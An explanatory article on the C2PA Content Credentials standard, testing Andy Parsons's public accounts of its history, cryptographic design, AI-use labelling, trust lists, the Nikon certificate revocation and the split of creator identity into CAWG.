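# Andy Parsons on the C2PA standard and how Content Credentials work

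## Andy Parsons, the Content Authenticity Initiative and the C2PA

Content Credentials are data records that accompany a photograph, video, sound recording or document and show which camera or program made it, what edits followed, and whether generative AI was used. Such facts are called provenance, a term from the art trade, where it means the history of a painting's owners. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which six technology and media companies formed in February 2021, writes the technical standard for Content Credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), a community that Adobe announced in 2019 and still leads, promotes the standard and supplies free software for using it.

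Andy Parsons runs the CAI for Adobe and sits on the C2PA's steering committee. He has a degree in electrical engineering from Tufts University, and Adobe's short company biography, *Andy Parsons*, lists earlier work as a founder and chief technology officer. He joined Adobe in 2020 to lead the initiative. By 2026 his title was Global Head of Content Authenticity, according to CEPIC's conference speaker listing, *Andy Parsons (Adobe/C2PA)*. In a talk that year, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Responsible AI in India Leadership Ethics & Global Impact* (2026), he called himself a "mere engineer" and unqualified to discuss policy. But in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, a written statement to senators, Parsons (2023) had asked Congress to consider making election campaigns use Content Credentials. He is an insider who wants the standard adopted, so his explanations are worth checking against documents.

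### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Metadata is information about a file stored alongside its content, such as the date of a photograph. Much of it is easy to change. John Collomosse, who leads Adobe's research programme on content authenticity, told Martin Cooper of BCS, the British professional body for computing, that this is true of EXIF, the format in which cameras record their settings. The C2PA standard uses cryptography to protect its own metadata.

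A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and altering a single pixel gives a completely different one, so a hash recorded earlier will expose a later change. A digital signature prevents a forger from replacing the recorded hash undetected. The signer keeps a private key secret and hands out a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can confirm that it fits the data. A certificate ties the public key to a name, and a certificate authority checks the name and vouches for it by signing the certificate. Web browsers use the same system to confirm that a bank's website really belongs to the bank.

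All of this technology is deliberately old. *Content Credentials & the C2PA* (Parsons and Rosenthol, 2024), a set of slides for a web-standards group, lists "minimum required novel technology" among the design goals. Parsons had given the same reason two years earlier in a podcast interview, TWiT's *FLOSS Weekly 699 Transcript* (2022), saying that certificates had been used for decades, so a blockchain was unnecessary.

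A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed this data and that nobody has changed it since. It cannot show that the data was true, so a false date can still have a valid signature.

### Why provenance and not detection

Since at least 2022, Parsons has argued against relying on software to detect faked media, though his reasons have shifted. On the podcast he called the detection of synthetic media an arms race that the good guys would probably lose. As with spam and computer viruses, every better detector shows forgers what they have to get past. He gave more immediate reasons in the Senate statement, saying that detectors misclassify too often for the public to rely on them and that their results tend to arrive after millions of people have seen and believed the fake.

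He gave no error rates, so the first complaint is hard to assess from the statement alone. The second applies to checks made after publication, but a platform could in principle run a detector at upload. Another argument in the statement seems stronger than either. Parsons imagined a candidate who uses AI to remove distracting background from a picture of herself shaking hands with voters. A flawless detector would still flag the picture, even though the handshake happened, and the label "AI" would not help a voter decide whether to believe it. Collomosse told Cooper more generally that software can detect the use of AI but not the intent to deceive. He added that, according to the human rights organisation WITNESS, most visual misinformation involves no AI or editing, only a real picture with a false story attached. A record of when and where the picture came from could sometimes expose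 the false story, which no detector of fakes can do.

Provenance is also limited because it depends on people choosing to supply it, and a forger has no reason to sign anything honestly. Parsons told the senators that once important material routinely carries credentials, people will learn to be sceptical of material without them. But Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the World Privacy Forum, point out that the absence of C2PA metadata can count against a piece of content. Parsons accepts in his own statement that some creators will leave credentials off for fear of reprisal, and they would come under suspicion along with the forgers.

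By August 2024 the position on detection had softened, at least in writing. Parsons and Rosenthol listed detection beside policy, education and provenance as "pillars" of transparency, whereas the Senate statement had said flatly that detection was not the answer. Parsons also overstated how alone the CAI was at the start. In Adobe's *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2024), he recalled that efforts against deepfakes in 2019 were "focused solely on detection", but Project Origin, a provenance effort for news, began that same year.

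### One standard, two bodies

The CAI began as a project to create a standard. In GetReal Security's *Today’s Fight Against Malicious Digital Media*, a participant describes a day-long meeting that The New York Times Company and Twitter co-sponsored at Adobe's San Jose headquarters in January 2020 to work toward an industry-wide standard for attributing digital content. A white paper followed in August.

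Parsons said on the podcast that Adobe's leadership knew early on that an Adobe-only solution would be foolish. The system needed social media companies, news organisations, broadcasters and Adobe's direct competitors, so no single company could own the specification. A record that Photoshop writes is of little use if the next program ignores it, and a competitor would have good reason to ignore a format that Adobe could change or start charging for.

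The companies needed a neutral host and chose the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. Its Joint Development Foundation (JDF) sets up standards bodies quickly. Parsons said the founders chose from ready-made options, including permissive licensing compatible with that of the web's standards body, and were at work within a couple of weeks. Setting up a non-profit from scratch, he said, would have taken months and "armies of attorneys". The JDF's *Membership Agreement Package* (2025) for the C2PA agrees with his account, offering new projects existing legal agreements, a choice of intellectual-property policies, non-profit status and a corporate structure.

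Under the agreement's intellectual-property policy, a company that leaves the C2PA stays bound, with some exclusions, by its promises to license patents covering whatever was already in the drafts. Without such a rule, a member could get its own patented method into the standard, leave, and then charge everyone else to use it.

Parsons usually leaves Project Origin out of his account of how the C2PA began. The BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Microsoft and The New York Times founded Project Origin in 2019 to attach proof of origin to news as it passes from publisher to audience. The founding announcement by C2PA (2021) says the new body would unify the technical specifications of the CAI and Project Origin, while both groups continued adoption, prototyping and education work in their own communities. Arm's *New C2PA Standards Group to Fight Disinformation* explains that the CAI handled capture, editing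 tools and the creative community, while Project Origin handled news publishing. Neither the 2022 podcast nor the Senate statement mentions Project Origin, so a listener could easily conclude that the C2PA grew out of the CAI alone.

Parsons has since been consistent about how the CAI and the C2PA divide the work. In *Twitter joins the C2PA steering committee*, a post from May 2021, he said that specification work was moving to the C2PA and that the CAI would turn to education, advocacy, prototypes and making different companies' tools work together. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, described the same division in 2026 and noted that people still use the names C2PA, CAI and Content Credentials interchangeably.

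### Parsons's history against the record

The C2PA's founding members in February 2021 were Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft, the chip designers Arm and Intel, and Truepic, which specialises in verifiable photography. Parsons's later accounts differ from the record in a few places.

The timeline in the 2024 slides contains a harmless error, listing five steering committee members at the C2PA's formation when there were six. C2PA (2021) counted all the founders, including Arm, as committee members that May, and Parsons did the same in his post about Twitter. The slide may count only the founders who stayed, since C2PA left Arm out when it listed the other committee members as Google joined in February 2024, which leaves five of the original six.

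In the Senate statement, Parsons wrote that Adobe co-founded the CAI "to promote adoption of the C2PA open standard". Read literally, this gets the order wrong, because the CAI is more than a year older than the C2PA, which released version 1.0 of the standard only in January 2022 (C2PA 2022). Parsons gave the right order on the podcast and in the slides, so he seems to have shortened the history here by giving the CAI's present job as its original one. But the shortened version hides that the standard descends in part from Adobe's own project, which a senator might have wanted to know.

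Parsons made a less excusable error in his February 2026 talk, when he said that Adobe, around the time he joined, contemplated a global standard with partners like Microsoft, the BBC, OpenAI and Sony. Microsoft and the BBC were founders. Sony joined the steering committee in March 2022, seven weeks after version 1.0, according to C2PA's dated announcements. OpenAI joined in May 2024 (C2PA, 2024). All four companies have since backed the standard, but the list is wrong about who was there at the planning stage, by more than three years in OpenAI's case. It also wrongly suggests that a leading maker of generative AI helped design the system from the outset. Parsons himself had written in 2024 that generative AI "as we know it today didn't exist" when the CAI began.

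### Membership and independence

The CAI had over 375 members in late 2021, when the C2PA's draft specification was out for comment, according to the CAI's *Exploring the Open Standard for Content Provenance*. Parsons reported more than 800 members in September 2022, more than 2,000 in November 2023 and more than 3,700 in October 2024. In his January 2026 annual review for the CAI, *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, he put the total above 6,000.

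He wrote there that the growth did not come from hype, regulation or any single technology shift. That is open to doubt, because the figure of 800 dates from two months before the release of ChatGPT, and in the same review he credits generative AI and new disclosure rules with speeding things up.

Membership in the CAI also indicates interest in Content Credentials, not use of them. Joining is free, and Parsons said on the podcast that applicants only have to send a logo and some information about their plans. C2PA (2026) wrote that more than 6,000 "members and affiliates have live applications" of Content Credentials. That number matches the CAI's membership, and members can join without having built anything, so it is probably a count of members presented, by accident or otherwise, as a count of working products.

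Parsons told the senators that the C2PA was an "independent non-profit standards organization". On voting, the charter in the JDF's agreement supports that description. Each member company has one vote on the steering committee, however many people it sends. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs 75 per cent of the active voting members. On a committee of nine, its size in August 2024, that would mean seven votes, so Adobe alone could neither force a decision through nor block one. Adobe's share of the votes has shrunk since, as Meta and Amazon joined in September 2024 and TikTok in July 2026. The JDF, not Adobe, owns the project's trademarks. Microsoft's Andrew Jenks chaired the C2PA when version 1.0 came out.

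"Non-profit" is also accurate, but the JDF is, as the C2PA notes, a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for business associations, not charities. Companies hold the seats on the steering committee, and most of them sell products or run services that the standard affects. The C2PA is independent of any one company but not of the industry.

Adobe influences the C2PA more through people and code than through votes. Leonard Rosenthol, the Adobe scientist who presented the 2024 slides with Parsons, chaired the technical working group when version 1.0 was released. According to the CAI's *Milestones in digital content provenance*, which calls the C2PA a "sister organization", the CAI's 2020 white paper gave the drafters a head start. Adobe also writes the open-source code that the CAI gives away and that runs in Photoshop. Developers who use this code to avoid reading the specification,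 which is long, get Adobe's interpretation of the specification. None of this makes the claim of independence false, but the CAI is Adobe's own initiative, run by an Adobe employee, so its enthusiasm for the C2PA is not outside endorsement.

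## How a signed manifest records edits and AI use

On TWiT's podcast in 2022, Parsons explained the process using the example of an artist working in Photoshop. The artist brings in existing files, which Parsons calls ingredients, combines them and exports a finished picture. As the artist works, Photoshop records the ingredients and the tools used. At export, it signs this record and binds it to the picture.

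The signed record is called a manifest. In its FAQ, C2PA (2025) divides a manifest into three parts. Assertions are single statements about the file, for example that someone cropped it. The claim lists the assertions by their hashes, and the claim signature is a digital signature on the claim. Changing an assertion changes its hash, which then no longer matches the claim, so one signature protects all the assertions.

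One assertion, the hard binding, ties the manifest to a file by recording a hash of the file's bytes. The manifest normally sits inside the file, but it cannot contain a hash of itself. In the method described in version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026), the program reserves space in the file, hashes everything outside that space, and then writes the manifest into the reserved space.

To invent as little as possible, the standard uses the existing X.509 format for certificates and JUMBF, a container format from the JPEG family, to hold the pieces together. In their 2024 slides, Parsons and Rosenthol also set the goal of allowing a blockchain without requiring one. C2PA's explainer for version 2.4 gives complexity, environmental concerns and problems of scale as reasons not to use one, although some members store credentials on blockchains.

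The CAI released its free code in June 2022, in three forms:

- A JavaScript kit displays the credentials of images on a web page and needs only a few lines of code.
- c2patool, a command-line program, reads and writes manifests and makes test certificates for people who want to experiment. Parsons said that Adobe Stock, the company's picture library, already used this approach for hundreds of thousands of downloads a day.
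- A library in the programming language Rust handles the encoding and signing for developers who want to build everything else themselves. Parsons's team chose Rust because it prevents many memory errors and produces programs small enough for cameras and phones.

### What a manifest has to disclose

Parsons stressed on the podcast that all of this is opt-in. An artist can take credit under a real name or a pseudonym. A photographer in a war zone can leave out her name, location and camera, any of which might put her in danger, and still show what edits she made. Parsons said the smallest possible record was a timestamp, perhaps with a thumbnail of the picture before editing.

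The minimum today is different. C2PA requires two assertions in every manifest, the hard binding and a list of actions, and Parsons mentioned neither. Thumbnails are optional. A trusted time-stamp, which an outside authority issues, is only recommended, though a manifest without one stops being valid when the signing certificate expires. Part of the mismatch arises because the current rule about actions came two years after the interview.

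The current C2PA format requires a claim to name the hardware or software that generated it, so a camera that signs its own pictures has to identify itself in some form. To keep her camera secret, the war photographer Parsons describes would have to leave the signing to a program she uses later.

Her location is easier to protect. When a program uses a signed file as an ingredient, it may delete some assertions from the earlier manifest if it records the deletion in its own claim. C2PA calls this redaction and forbids it for actions and hard bindings, so a program that follows the rules cannot use it to hide an AI edit.

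### A worked example

Suppose that a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard and opens it in an editor that does too. She crops it, uses generative fill, an AI tool that paints new content into a selected area, to replace part of the background, and exports the result. Write *F* for the bytes of the file outside the manifest, *A₁* to *Aₙ* for the assertions and *H* for the hash function. Each device or program then computes:

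- file hash = *H*(*F*), which goes into the hard binding
- claim *C* = the tool's name, *H*(*A₁*), …, *H*(*Aₙ*)
- signature *s* = Sign(private key, *C*)

A checking tool later computes Verify(public key, *C*, *s*), which succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly this claim. The table shows both manifests in simplified form, with invented four-character hashes in place of real SHA-256 hashes, which have 64 characters.

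| Part | Camera's manifest | Editor's manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Created by camera capture (hash 41c8) | Opened; cropped; edited with generative AI (hash b7e2) |
| Ingredient | None | The camera's photograph (hash 0d95) |
| Hard binding | File hash 7c1e (assertion's own hash 93aa) | File hash 5d27 (assertion's own hash e614) |
| Claim | Camera's name, 41c8, 93aa | Editor's name, b7e2, 0d95, e614 |
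| Signature | Camera's key | Editor's key |

The exported file carries both manifests, and the editor's ingredient assertion links them by including a hash of the camera's manifest. When a file has more sources, the links branch into what Parsons called a graph and C2PA compares to a family tree. An ingredient can be a parent (the file someone opened and changed), a component (a clip placed in a longer video) or an input (a prompt given to an AI model).

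If one pixel changes, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the hard binding. The checker might get 88f0, for example, where the binding has 5d27. The signature and the assertions still pass, so the checker can report that the record is intact but the picture is not the one the editor signed. It cannot determine what changed or why, and the check fails in the same way whether a social media site compressed the picture or a forger altered it.

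If a forger changes one assertion, replacing "edited with generative AI" with an edit by hand, the list of actions hashes to 1a09 while the claim still records b7e2. If the forger also updates the hash in the claim, the editor's signature no longer matches the claim. The forger can then only sign the new claim with a different key, and whether a checker accepts that signature depends on the certificate behind the key.

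**If someone deletes the whole manifest**, which here means both records, the picture still opens normally, but the checker has no signature to verify and no hash to compare. It finds a file without credentials and no sign of tampering, just as it would if the photographer had used an old camera.

Deleting only the editor's manifest and leaving the camera's does not hide the AI edit, because the camera's hard binding contains the hash 7c1e, while the exported file hashes to 5d27.

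C2PA's explainer says that people can remove a manifest, which conflicts with how Parsons has described it. He said on the podcast that the signed data "inextricably travels" with the media, and he told the senators that it was "indelibly part of the content". Parsons was right in the narrow sense that nobody can move a manifest to a different picture undetected, because the hashes will not match. The manifest is therefore useless without its file, but the file still works after the manifest is removed.

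He clearly knew this, because in the same Senate statement he warned that platforms might strip the data, asked Congress to make them keep it, and described watermarks that can lead back to a lost record. He also used the accurate term "tamper evident" there, but "indelibly" is wrong, and a senator who remembered that word would draw the wrong conclusion from a picture with no credentials.

The exported file no longer contains the original pixels, so nobody can recompute the hash 7c1e from it. The editing software therefore has to check the photograph when adding it as an ingredient and record the result, which C2PA made compulsory in version 2.1. Anyone checking the file later can still verify the camera's signature, but must rely on the software's report that the photograph matched. Faulty or malicious software could attach a genuine camera record to a picture that the camera never took.

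### Recording the use of AI

The editor's list in the example begins with "opened" because, since version 2.1 (September 2024), C2PA has required every standard manifest to begin its history with either "created" or "opened". Parsons and Rosenthol had announced the change in their slides the month before, as one of the improvements meant to better identify uses of AI. Without this requirement, a program could open an AI-generated picture, crop it and sign a manifest that listed only the crop, with no sign that an earlier file existed.

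Checking tools test the first action separately from the cryptography. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification*, which defines a format for reporting check results, includes a sample report in which the signature is valid and all the hashes match. The report still lists a failure, because the first action is neither "created" nor "opened".

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide for developers, repeats the rule but adds that both the "created" and "opened" actions need an associated ingredient. An "opened" action does need one, because it has to point to the earlier file. But C2PA's own example of a newly generated AI picture has a "created" action with no ingredient. This small difference can spread when developers learn the standard from the CAI's materials.

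Actions can also carry a digital source type, a code from an IPTC vocabulary for where content came from. Parsons could not have covered this on the podcast, because C2PA added the field to actions a month later. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide to version 2.4, lists three codes for generative AI:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model made the whole file, without existing media as a main input |
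| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Someone used generative AI to extend, correct or enhance the file |
| compositeSynthetic | The file mixes several elements, at least one of them from generative AI |

Another code marks human edits. The distinctions are useful, but the guide's examples apply them inconsistently. One example uses the code for AI-assisted changes when a program removes a tree from a photograph, while another uses the code for wholly generated media when a program enhances an existing file. Two programs following different examples could label much the same edit differently, and a display that relied on the code alone might present a retouched photograph as entirely artificial.

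An action can also record the region it affected. In the tree example, the region is a 415 by 390 pixel rectangle, which a display could outline on the picture. In a video, the region can combine an area with a time range, such as a speaker's face between 32.5 and 47 seconds. C2PA recommends recording the region but does not require it, because some editing tools do not work within clear boundaries.

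The 2024 slides also promised information about the "recipe" of AI-generated content. To record this, a program can store the prompt, the reference images and settings such as the random seed, each as an input ingredient. It can also point to the training data, as Parsons had suggested in 2022. Version 2.4 adds an assertion for the type of model, with optional fields for the model's name and for how closely a human supervised the work. Prompts can contain personal information, so C2PA advises programs to get the writer's consent before including them.

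A program can only record information it has. If someone pastes in a generated image that has no manifest, the program may label it as AI-generated, but only if it can identify it as such, for instance because it called the image generator itself.

### The candidate's handshake

Parsons used the candidate's retouched handshake photograph to argue against a bare "AI" label. He also predicted in the Senate statement that most content would soon contain some AI-generated pixels and that almost all would have passed through AI-assisted tools. If so, a label for any use of AI cannot separate honest pictures from deceptive ones. For example, if 90 per cent of honest campaign pictures and 90 per cent of deceptive ones carry the label, seeing it does not help a voter tell which kind she is looking at.

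The argument is sound against that label but weaker against a more specific one. The voter would learn a great deal from "Wholly generated by AI", since a wholly generated image of a handshake is not a photograph of anything that happened. C2PA's source types already allow this distinction.

A full manifest would show that the campaign opened an existing photograph and used AI on a marked area behind the candidate, and it would include a thumbnail of the original so the voter could see what was removed. But the marked area and the thumbnail are optional. Without them, the voter learns only that someone edited the photograph with generative AI, which is little more than they would learn from the label Parsons complained about.

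Parsons was also too quick to treat the edit as harmless. He told the senators that such "journalistic editing" happens every day. Yet on the podcast he had said that credentials would help photojournalists show that their edits met the standards of the Associated Press or The New York Times, and he gave adding or removing a police car as an example of something to rule out. Clearing a background could be tidying or deception, depending on whether it removed a litter bin or a crowd of protesters. Software can mark the edited area, but a person has to decide whether the change matters, and Parsons does say that he wants to leave that decision to the public.

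### What the signature leaves open

Even a detailed manifest contains only what tools and people reported. C2PA separates assertions that the signer vouches for from those that a program gathered from elsewhere, such as text that a user typed in. A validly signed manifest could therefore contain a false caption that the signer never endorsed. For example, the caption might say that a candidate is shaking hands with voters when the people in the photo are the candidate's staff. Someone could also point a signing camera at a screen showing a fake image. The camera would correctly record that it took a photograph, but the list of actions would not show what it had photographed.

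The history can also have gaps. If someone crops a picture in a program that doesn't support the standard and then opens it in one that does, the crop may never appear in the record. C2PA says that whoever signs the next manifest implicitly vouches for the crop, even though the signer may not know about it. Since version 2.3, the standard has recommended that programs declare whether their list of actions is complete. Unless a program declares its list complete, a viewer cannot take a list with no AI edits as evidence that none were made.

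C2PA and its critics disagree about how far the records can be trusted. The explainer for version 2.4 gives the example of a human rights defender whose signed footage of police violence is more likely to be admitted in court. Golaszewski (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a summary of a longer security study, calls the standard promising but advises against relying on it yet for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures. Nineteen months before this warning, C2PA had said that version 2.1 addressed all publicly disclosed vulnerabilities.

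## Trust lists and the identity of the signer

The forger in the worked example can alter the record and sign it again with a new key, and the new signature will verify. Cryptography cannot prevent this, because anyone can generate a key and make a certificate for it. A checking tool therefore needs a trust list of the certificate authorities it accepts. If the forger's certificate does not lead back to one of them, the tool reports an untrusted signer, even though every hash matches.

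### The browser lock

On TWiT's podcast, Parsons compared this system to the lock icon that web browsers show beside an address. People who send their social security numbers to a website do not inspect its certificate. They rely on browser makers and certificate authorities, which agree on common rules in an industry group, the CA/Browser Forum. Parsons wanted Content Credentials to work the same way, so that viewers would need to trust the system but would not have to know the signer.

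C2PA and the web both use X.509 certificates and chains of authorities, but their certificates show different things. A web certificate shows that its holder controls a domain, so a customer can compare that name with the bank she meant to visit. A certificate under the C2PA's official list identifies a product, such as a phone or an editing program, so a viewer can learn that a genuine phone signed a picture, but not who was holding the phone.

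The likely attacker is also different. A bank keeps its own key and has good reason to guard it, but a camera maker puts keys into devices it sells to strangers, some of whom may want the camera to sign something false. C2PA says it keeps its own trust list instead of using the browsers' because only trusted entities should be able to issue Content Credentials.

Parsons also said on the podcast that people could trust the system because it would be open, and that it "can't cost anything". The specification and the CAI's code are free, but a recognised signature may not be. According to the C2PA's *FAQs*, certificate authorities set their own fees, and a company must complete a legal process before its product can get a certificate. Open code also doesn't show who decides which signers to accept. Kaye and Dixon found in 2025 that the criteria for the C2PA's temporary list were not public.

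### What a check can establish

Since version 2.1, the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, has defined three states for a manifest:

| State | What the checker has confirmed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | The manifest has the required structure | The signature or hashes may not match |
| Valid | The signature and hashes match | The signer could be anyone |
| Trusted | The signer's certificate leads to an accepted authority | The record could be false |

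The CAI's Rust library uses similar terms. It reports a manifest as invalid, valid or trusted, according to docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState*. But in their August 2024 slides, Parsons and Rosenthol called a manifest "well-formed" if its hashes matched and "C2PA valid" if its signer was on a trust list. Anyone who learned the terms from those slides would now read "valid" as a stronger result than it is.

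Even a trusted manifest does not mean the picture is true, since someone can photograph a staged accident with a conforming phone. C2PA says it does not judge whether provenance data is true. Parsons and Rosenthol wrote in their slides that trust is not binary and that a person, not a machine, has to judge it using a series of signals.

People may also distrust an honest signer whose certificate is not on the list. Kaye and Dixon cite an electoral researcher who described the use of C2PA to sign media during an election observation mission. Some of the certificates were not on an accepted list, and the researcher said the resulting warnings of "unknown" origin would confuse people and cause distrust.

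### From the interim list to the Conformance Program

The C2PA's public checking site, Verify, at first used an interim list to determine which signers to recognise. Version 2.0 of the specification introduced an official list for hardware and software in January 2024, but the list was not yet in use. Seven months later, Parsons and Rosenthol still wrote "LOTS of details to work out!" on their slide about it.

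Most of those details became the Conformance Program, which decides whether a product may obtain a certificate under the official list. Parsons co-chairs the task force behind it, according to his speaker profile for a conference in Singapore in May 2026. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* was written by one of the three co-chairs and names the other two, so Parsons must have written it. In it, he compares the program to the testing of Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. This is a better comparison than the browser lock because those schemes also certify products rather than their owners, although a Bluetooth headset rarely has to resist an owner who wants to falsify its output.

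Parsons dates the program's "soft launch" to a summit at Cornell Tech on 4 June 2025, and IPTC (2025) also reported a launch there. But *Reflecting on the 2025 Content Authenticity Summit at Cornell Tech* (Content Authenticity Initiative, 2025), from the following week, described work toward the launch as ongoing. Paquin (2025), a member of the C2PA's technical working group, dated the release of version 0.1 to around mid-June.

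To take part, a company signs an agreement with the C2PA and provides evidence that its product follows the specification and meets the security requirements. The requirements cover the signing key, the environment where the product creates the record, and how the product protects the content and assertions while handling them. The program began with two security levels, and the certificate records which one the product reached. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the top level. Some products must also prove their condition when they request a certificate, for example through a check built into the hardware.

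The word "conforming" may suggest more outside testing than took place at first. Trust Over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025) summarises a talk about the program, given shortly before it opened. It says that applicants in the first phase would declare their own compliance, because auditing was complex and the organisers wanted to start quickly. The C2PA itself describes a process of evaluation and vetting. Both accounts can be accurate if the C2PA reviews evidence that applicants put together, but this is weaker than a laboratory test.

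IPTC reported that Parsons, speaking in Toronto on 16 April 2026, said only conforming hardware and software can obtain certificates that trace back to the official list. This matches the C2PA's rules. At the same event, IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, described taking IPTC's signing tool through the program, so the program is open to more than phone and camera makers.

### What happens to older signatures

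The C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Certificates already on it work until they expire, but the C2PA adds no new ones. The C2PA promises that content signed while such a certificate was in force will "always be considered valid" under the older rules.

That promise depends on a trusted time-stamp to prove when a file was signed, so a photograph signed in 2024 without one could still fail a later check. Checking tools also do not have to use the interim list, but those that use both lists must show which one a signer came from.

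The changeover has been untidy, and whether a signer appeared as trusted depended partly on which website the viewer used. Early in 2026, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, the Verify site still used the interim list and had no date for switching to the new one. By that description, the C2PA's own site would not have recognised a product whose certificate was only under the new list. IPTC's checking tool avoided the problem by showing separate results for the CAI, IPTC and C2PA lists.

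### Nikon's revoked certificates

A certificate authority can revoke, or withdraw, a certificate before it expires. A fault in Nikon's Z6 III camera tested this part of the system in 2025. On 27 August, Nikon released software that let the camera sign pictures, and on 4 September it confirmed the fault. The photographer Adam Horshack had got the camera to sign a picture from another camera that had no certificate. He later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane.

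PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) and Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. Nikon told customers that they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of provenance, so honest photographers lost that proof too. Cameras that already held a certificate could still sign pictures until their owners connected them to Nikon's service.

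The forged pictures still passed on public verification sites. PetaPixel explained that the available tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, and Horshack's pictures failed once he forced the tools to check. The specification allows this default. A revoked certificate counts as a failure, but skipping the online check produces only an informational note.

If the online check were compulsory, the checking tool would have to contact the certificate authority, which could then learn that someone was examining a file from that signer. C2PA recommends that the signing product fetch the certificate's status and store it in the manifest, so that the checking tool doesn't have to contact the authority. This would not have caught Horshack's first forgery, because Nikon's certificates were valid when he made it.

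Time-stamps create a similar difficulty. The CAI's documentation presents it as an advantage that a time-stamped signature remains valid after the signer's certificate is revoked. This is sensible if a thief steals a key, because pictures signed before the theft are still genuine. But if a camera was faulty from its first day, the same rule could protect forgeries made before anyone noticed the fault.

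The case also contradicts the claim in the C2PA's FAQs that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptography. Horshack broke no cryptography when he gave a genuine camera a false picture to sign. The program's security requirements exist to prevent this kind of attack.

### How identity left the core standard

In 2022, Parsons told the podcast that a manifest could also carry a person's identity. He said it could include a decentralised identifier, which its owner controls without a company account, and verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about a person. A verifiable credential can reveal one fact and hide the rest, so a bar customer could prove she is old enough to drink without showing her name or address.

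The users Parsons had in mind ranged from the artist who wants credit to the war photographer who has to stay anonymous. His account matched the C2PA standard of the time, since version 1.1 had a section on verifiable credentials. He also acknowledged that little was ready. Photoshop could only confirm that a user controlled an account, such as one on Instagram, and he declined to call that identity.

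Version 2.0 removed the section, the names of people in assertion metadata, and an assertion that creators could use to refuse AI training. Parsons and Rosenthol summed up the new rule as "The How not the Who". The C2PA would record how someone made a file, and the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) would write a separate specification for stating who made it.

C2PA says it made the change to protect privacy. A core standard that does not name people or organisations can go into every phone and camera without exposing their owners. The change also made the official trust list workable, because an authority that has evaluated a phone can vouch for the phone but knows nothing about the person using it.

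IPTC's report from Toronto dates version 2.0 of the specification to early 2025, a year too late. The specification's history gives January 2024, and so does IPTC's managing director, Quinn (2025), in *C2PA and Media Provenance updates*. Parsons and Rosenthol's slides from August 2024 already list the version as available.

In his November 2023 Senate statement, Parsons said that provenance labels would let people know "who created it, signed it". Within three months, the core standard no longer covered who created the content. Content Credentials can still name a creator, but only when the software also supports CAWG's specification.

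### Two signatures in one manifest

CAWG formed about a month after version 2.0 and joined the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a separate standards group, in March 2025. Adobe still has influence there. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap* lists Eric Scouten, who works on identity standards at the CAI, as one of CAWG's co-chairs.

The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* adds a person's or organisation's signature inside the manifest. If the photographer in the worked example wanted credit, the software would combine two signatures:

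- identity signature *p* = Sign(photographer's key, hashes of selected assertions)
- tool signature *s* = Sign(editor's key, *C*), where the claim *C* now also lists the hash of the identity assertion

The photographer's signature covers hashes specific to this picture, which is meant to stop anyone from copying her identity assertion onto another picture. The editing program's signature covers the whole record. A checker evaluates the two signatures separately, so a trusted program can sign a file whose author is unknown. Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) show this division in a single credential. The thumbnail, actions and ingredients come from C2PA, while the identity and AI-training preferences come from CAWG.

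Individuals often won't have their own certificate. CAWG lets an intermediary, called an identity claims aggregator, check a person's social media accounts or identity documents and issue a credential for each file. The viewer then has to trust the intermediary as well as the editing program. News organisations can use certificates on a list that IPTC runs, which includes those of Agence France-Presse and France Télévisions. Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification recommends CAWG's method for stating the identity of people and organisations.

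### Media groups want the "who" back

Some media groups think the split removed what they needed most. Bruce MacCormack, who chairs IPTC's provenance committee, told the Toronto meeting that "C2PA alone is insufficient". He was speaking for groups in music, entertainment, advertising and news, which want software makers to implement CAWG's specification too. Jeremy Lockhorn of the American Association of Advertising Agencies wanted a single standard that his industry could implement once. He added that neither C2PA nor CAWG specifies what metadata an advertisement should include.

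Parsons's own example supports MacCormack. On the podcast he said the bare minimum is to prove that a video presented as coming from the BBC really does. A certificate for a camera or editing program cannot prove that. A viewer needs either a CAWG identity assertion or a checking tool that accepts an extra list of publishers. Quinn notes that the makers of checking tools can choose whether to support such lists.

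In their slides, Parsons and Rosenthol answer the objection by sending publishers to CAWG and allowing additional trust lists. This is technically adequate, but a publisher has to persuade every platform to support a second specification before readers see the publisher's name. At the Toronto meeting, Tim Murphy, who makes training videos for the CAI, compared C2PA to the nutrition label on a soup can and CAWG identity to the brand on the front, which shoppers usually look at first.

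### Privacy and the limits of opt-in

Privacy advocates worry that governments and companies could misuse Content Credentials. Kaye and Dixon quote the C2PA's own study of possible harms, which describes a government that issues digital certificates to all its citizens. If the law then required journalists to attach their identity to what they post, the government could use the signed files to persecute them. The study also warns that a product could follow the specification and still sell its users' information.

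Removing names from the core standard reduces these risks but doesn't eliminate them. Kaye and Dixon cite an election specialist who warned that metadata can identify a particular smartphone and, through it, the owner. Even after redaction, the record of the deletion can show what type of information was removed.

Parsons's main reply is that credentials are opt-in. He also said on the podcast that a working system needs no cookies and no contact with a server. This is true of the basic design, because a camera can sign offline and a program can check a signature offline, but getting a time-stamp or a fresh revocation status involves a server.

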